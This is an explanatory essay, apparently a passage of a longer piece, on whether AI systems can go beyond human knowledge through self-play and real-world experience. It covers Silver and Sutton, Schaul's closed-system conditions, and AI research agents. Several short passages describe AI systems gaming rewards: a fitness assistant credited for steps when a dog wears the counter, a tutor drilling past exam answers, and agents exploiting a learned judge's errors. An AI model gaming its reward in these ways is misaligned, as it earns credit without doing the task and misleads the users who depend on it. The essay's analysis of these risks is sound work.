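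The 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model solves in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target by then. Comparing self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is more informative. Ordinary training never solved 1,346 of them, and self-play solved almost a tenth of these, although it also ran for twice as many attempts. In curves fitted to the results, the long-run share of targets solved is about 7 percent higher for self-play.

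Bailey and colleagues also tried a version in which the proposer saw no targets and had no guide. It kept writing problems that the solver found difficult, but in the end the solver solved no more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning had. The solver may have improved at other mathematics, which the experiment did not measure.

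## Can experience of the open world take the place of a game's rules?

Bailey's proposer needed target theorems to write useful problems. Humanity had no targets or outside teacher, yet it still got from stone tools to proof checkers. This is the basis of Yudkowsky's remark in the MIRI reply that civilisation taught itself by a kind of self-play. If he is right, humanity went far beyond its starting point without anyone's examples, and a machine might do the same in less time.

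### Civilisation as self-play

The comparison is partly sound, because people competed with other people of about the same ability, so their contests stayed close, as AlphaGo Zero's did. Better walls, for example, led to better siege engines, which led to still better walls. Each generation practised on problems the previous one had created.

But unlike a Go player, people mostly had to learn things that did not follow from what they already knew. Two villages could not settle whether a mushroom was poisonous by arguing, so somebody had to eat it. Learning this way was slow, and mistakes did harm. A village that planted the wrong crop found out at harvest and went hungry, whereas a program is not harmed by losing a practice game. Humanity survived its mistakes because many groups tried different things at once, over hundreds of generations.

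Chollet credits culture, tools and environment, which he thinks had to develop together with the mind. A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, supports part of this. Each participant had five tries at moving weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The next person in a chain of five saw the last settings and speeds and continued from there. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants understood the physics no better than earlier ones. In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster. The theories were mostly too simple, and they narrowed what the next person tried.

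The improvement therefore came from the chain of participants rather than from any one brain, as Chollet would expect. The chain also had no outside teacher, as Yudkowsky would point out, but it had a track that measured every wheel correctly whatever the participants believed. Without the track, they could have passed on only opinions. The task was tiny, though, and had a single number to improve, so it is weak evidence about how people developed writing or law.

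Chollet also observes that as knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky replies that this happens because human brains can't hold all that knowledge and every newborn has to learn from scratch. Software can copy what an earlier version learned, which gives it an advantage over human culture, but copying only preserves existing knowledge.

### The case against relying on human data

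David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI into periods. Programs like AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge, but only in simulators with exact rewards. Language models then learned from human text and could handle a much wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton think they lost the ability to discover things for themselves. An "era of experience" would combine the range of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge.

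"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that human data imposes a limit. Developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and new theorems and inventions are not in the existing data. The paper also objects to training in which a person judges an action before anyone has seen its results. A Go teacher who graded moves by eye in 2016, for example, might have marked down the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer. The paper accepts human opinion that reports a consequence, so someone who has eaten a cake provides a better reward than an expert who has only read the recipe.

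Their historical example is an agent trained to reason as people did in its day. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and an agent that only imitated them would have kept reasoning in the old way.

The argument from missing theorems is weaker than it looks, because a theorem can be absent from the data while everything needed to prove it is there. Scientific archives also hold measurements whose implications nobody has worked out. Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that agents trained around human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", since even chess models that only imitated weak players became stronger than any of those players. But their argument is hard to refute for facts that nobody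 has observed yet.

They propose four changes:

- The agent would live through one long stream of experience, instead of short conversations that it then forgets.
- It would act on the world directly, for example by running programs or operating laboratory equipment.
- Its rewards would come from measured results.
- It would plan with a model of how the world responds, and might reason in ways unlike human language.

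A health assistant of this kind could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would predict the effect of each on the person's heart rate and sleep, and later correct the prediction. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves in much the same way, but it could play another million games when its predictions were wrong.

Silver and Sutton report no experiments of their own. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more. It is a good example of experience exceeding human data in quantity, but that experience came from a proof checker, which is much closer to the scoring rule of Go than to a patient's health.

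### Silver's company

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The company goes further than the 2025 paper because it plans to use no human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors, describes a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* adds that the system should rediscover language, science and mathematics and then surpass them. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge.

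Intelligence can arise without human data, as it did through evolution. The venture-capital firm EQT Ventures points out that early organisms had no intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback, yet evolution eventually produced minds that do mathematics. But this took billions of years and a whole planet of organisms, and nobody knows how much of that a computer could skip.

Where the superlearner would get its experience also matters. Sequoia's announcement describes it as learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulator. Sutton, who has co-founded his own company, Oak Lab, doubts that a simulator is enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his "big world hypothesis": the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If that is correct, a system in a built world can learn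 a great deal but will eventually be limited by what its builders left out.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Its new science lead is Wojciech Czarnecki, first author of the spinning-top study, and its head of reinforcement learning is Junhyuk Oh, who in 2025 was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn mentions no research result. Until the company publishes one, the evidence for its approach is mostly the results of Silver's earlier programs in games.

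### Three conditions for a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind considers the opposite case, a system that receives no new information. He imagines an observer outside the system who wants the agent inside to become good at something. The observer can't communicate with the agent, so the agent has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability if three conditions hold: its feedback is informative and keeps matching what the observer wants, its experience covers everything the observer cares about, and it has enough computing power and capacity. He expects the third condition to become less of a problem as computers improve.

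The feedback condition is especially hard to meet because nothing inside the system corrects errors in the feedback that the agent uses to correct its behaviour. The table applies the conditions to three activities.

| Condition | Go | Science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Exact and immediate | Experiments are often slow and noisy, and no instrument measures whether a question matters | No score exists, so a trained judge has to stand in for people |
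| Coverage | Good for normal play, but KataGo's practice missed the rings | Somebody has to decide where to look, and a closed system cannot look outside | Human text gives a broad start, which can narrow as a model trains on its own output |
| Scale | Millions of games in days | Calculation is cheap but laboratory work is not | Text is cheap to produce |

Go comes closest to meeting all three, and even there coverage failed. In Nim the feedback was exact too, but not informative enough.

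Schaul thinks no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback for conversation. Predicting the next word has a definite right answer, but it is not what users want from the model. People's preferences reflect what users want, but if the system has to collect them, it is no longer closed. Training a network to imitate those preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Schaul proposes having the agent play many small "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. After some play, another critic would decide which games had been worth playing. He leaves open how to build that critic.

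Schaul asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers who deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years. They might get very far in logic and mathematics, but if none of them had ever looked through a telescope, they would never work out how many moons Jupiter has. Here the data processing inequality does limit a learner. Unlike the best move in Go, which follows from the rules, the number of moons does not follow from anything the philosophers know, so no computation can reduce their uncertainty about it.

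The example doesn't contradict Schaul, because a guess about Jupiter can't be checked from inside the circle, so the feedback condition isn't met. But the same is true of most questions in chemistry, medicine and history. His conclusion that a closed system can improve almost without limit therefore applies much better to reasoning than to knowledge of the world.

Schaul's own example is an agent in a closed system that proves statements in Lean, earns a point for every new proof, stores useful intermediate results, and one day proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two years after his paper, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is a striking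 example of going beyond human knowledge with the help of an exact verifier. But the system was not closed, because Claude had learned from human mathematics and worked with a mathematician.

### Slow results and misleading rewards

An agent that learns from the open world can't make the world run faster. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its short run, which took three days. If each game had taken a day, like a quick laboratory experiment, the run would have taken over 13,000 years, or 13 years if split among a thousand laboratories. An experiment can yield more information than a game, whose result is a single win or loss, so an agent might need fewer experiments than AlphaGo Zero needed games, but it would still need far more than three days.

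Delay also makes it harder to tell which action caused the result. If someone's blood pressure falls after six months of advice, the cause could be any of a hundred suggestions, or none of them. AlphaGo Zero's search helped with this problem by trying alternatives to each move in a simulator, but nobody can return a patient to the tenth week to try different advice. A learned model of the patient would allow simulated restarts, though its errors would mislead the agent until real results corrected them.

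Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials cannot finish overnight, and suggest that this may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. How strong the brake is depends on how much of research consists of waiting. If a share $w$ of the time goes on things that cannot speed up, and the rest becomes $b$ times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/b}.$$

If half the time is waiting, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky considers AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. By this formula, waiting would have to take up only about 2 percent of the time. His guess may be closer than this suggests, because the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same experiments, and he says fast thinkers would choose smaller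 ones that finish sooner. That is possible in much of computer science, but less so in medicine, where researchers have to wait for a disease to progress.

A system can also easily earn a real-world reward without doing the task. Silver and Sutton say that measurable signals are plentiful and list dozens, including exam results, profit and energy consumption. But a fitness assistant rewarded for steps would score well if its user attached the step counter to a dog, and a Spanish tutor could raise exam results by drilling the answers to past papers. This can't happen in Go, because winning under the rules is the whole task. Even in mathematics, Bailey's proposer could earn high rewards for problems of little use.

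To prevent this, Silver and Sutton would let users' satisfaction adjust the reward over time, so that a user who noticed the dog could get the reward changed. They compare this to how people revise a target when others start gaming it, and concede that the method guarantees nothing. It should work when users soon see the consequences for themselves. But if a treatment's side effects appear after ten years, the user's satisfaction in the first year is another opinion formed before the result is known, and the rewards were supposed to replace such opinions.

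### AI systems that do AI research

Research on AI is probably the closest current test of these ideas. It's open-ended, but most of its experiments run on computers, and some of their results are easy to measure. If AI systems can't improve through their own experience in this field, they are unlikely to do so in medicine.

The Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes an experiment that year in which nearly a thousand AI agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks on the preprint site alphaXiv. They produced 936 studies with code and data, repeated one another's calculations, publicly withdrew claims that turned out wrong, and gave failed experiments the same weight as successes. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. By rerunning the experiments,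 the reviewers found errors that a reader of the manuscript would have missed.

Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without knowing which were which.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents did best where they could check their work by running code, and worse where somebody had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing, as one would expect from Schaul's feedback condition. They also tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, which is a failure of coverage. People set the general directions and budgets, and afterwards had to work out which results deserved attention. The scores are weak evidence, since AI judges may favour the way AI systems write,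 and the gaps in novelty and significance are small.

Stronger systems may already do better. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day, and that evaluators say Anthropic's pace of development has doubled. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line, but the pace is harder to verify because it depends on what counts as a unit of progress.

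Even if AI did double the speed of research, the feedback loop might not sustain itself. Suppose each generation of AI makes research $s$ times as fast, but the next generation takes $d$ times as much work. The time between generations is then multiplied by $d/s$ each time. If $s = 2$ and $d = 1.5$, a first gap of 12 months shrinks to 9 and then 6.75, and all later generations would arrive within four years unless something else intervened. If $s = 2$ and $d = 3$, the gap grows to 18 and then 27 months, even though research speed doubles with each generation. Waiting for experiments makes the first outcome less likely, because it brings $s$ closer to 1 as the other work gets faster.

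Chollet thinks science already shows how such loops behave. Science has used its own results to improve its tools for centuries, yet he argues that physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. On this view, each advance makes the next one harder by about as much as it helps. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this description of recent science but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to find inside a single AI system. He also points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite its own bottlenecks. To decide which view fits AI research, someone would have to measure how the speed of research and the work required change over several generations of systems.
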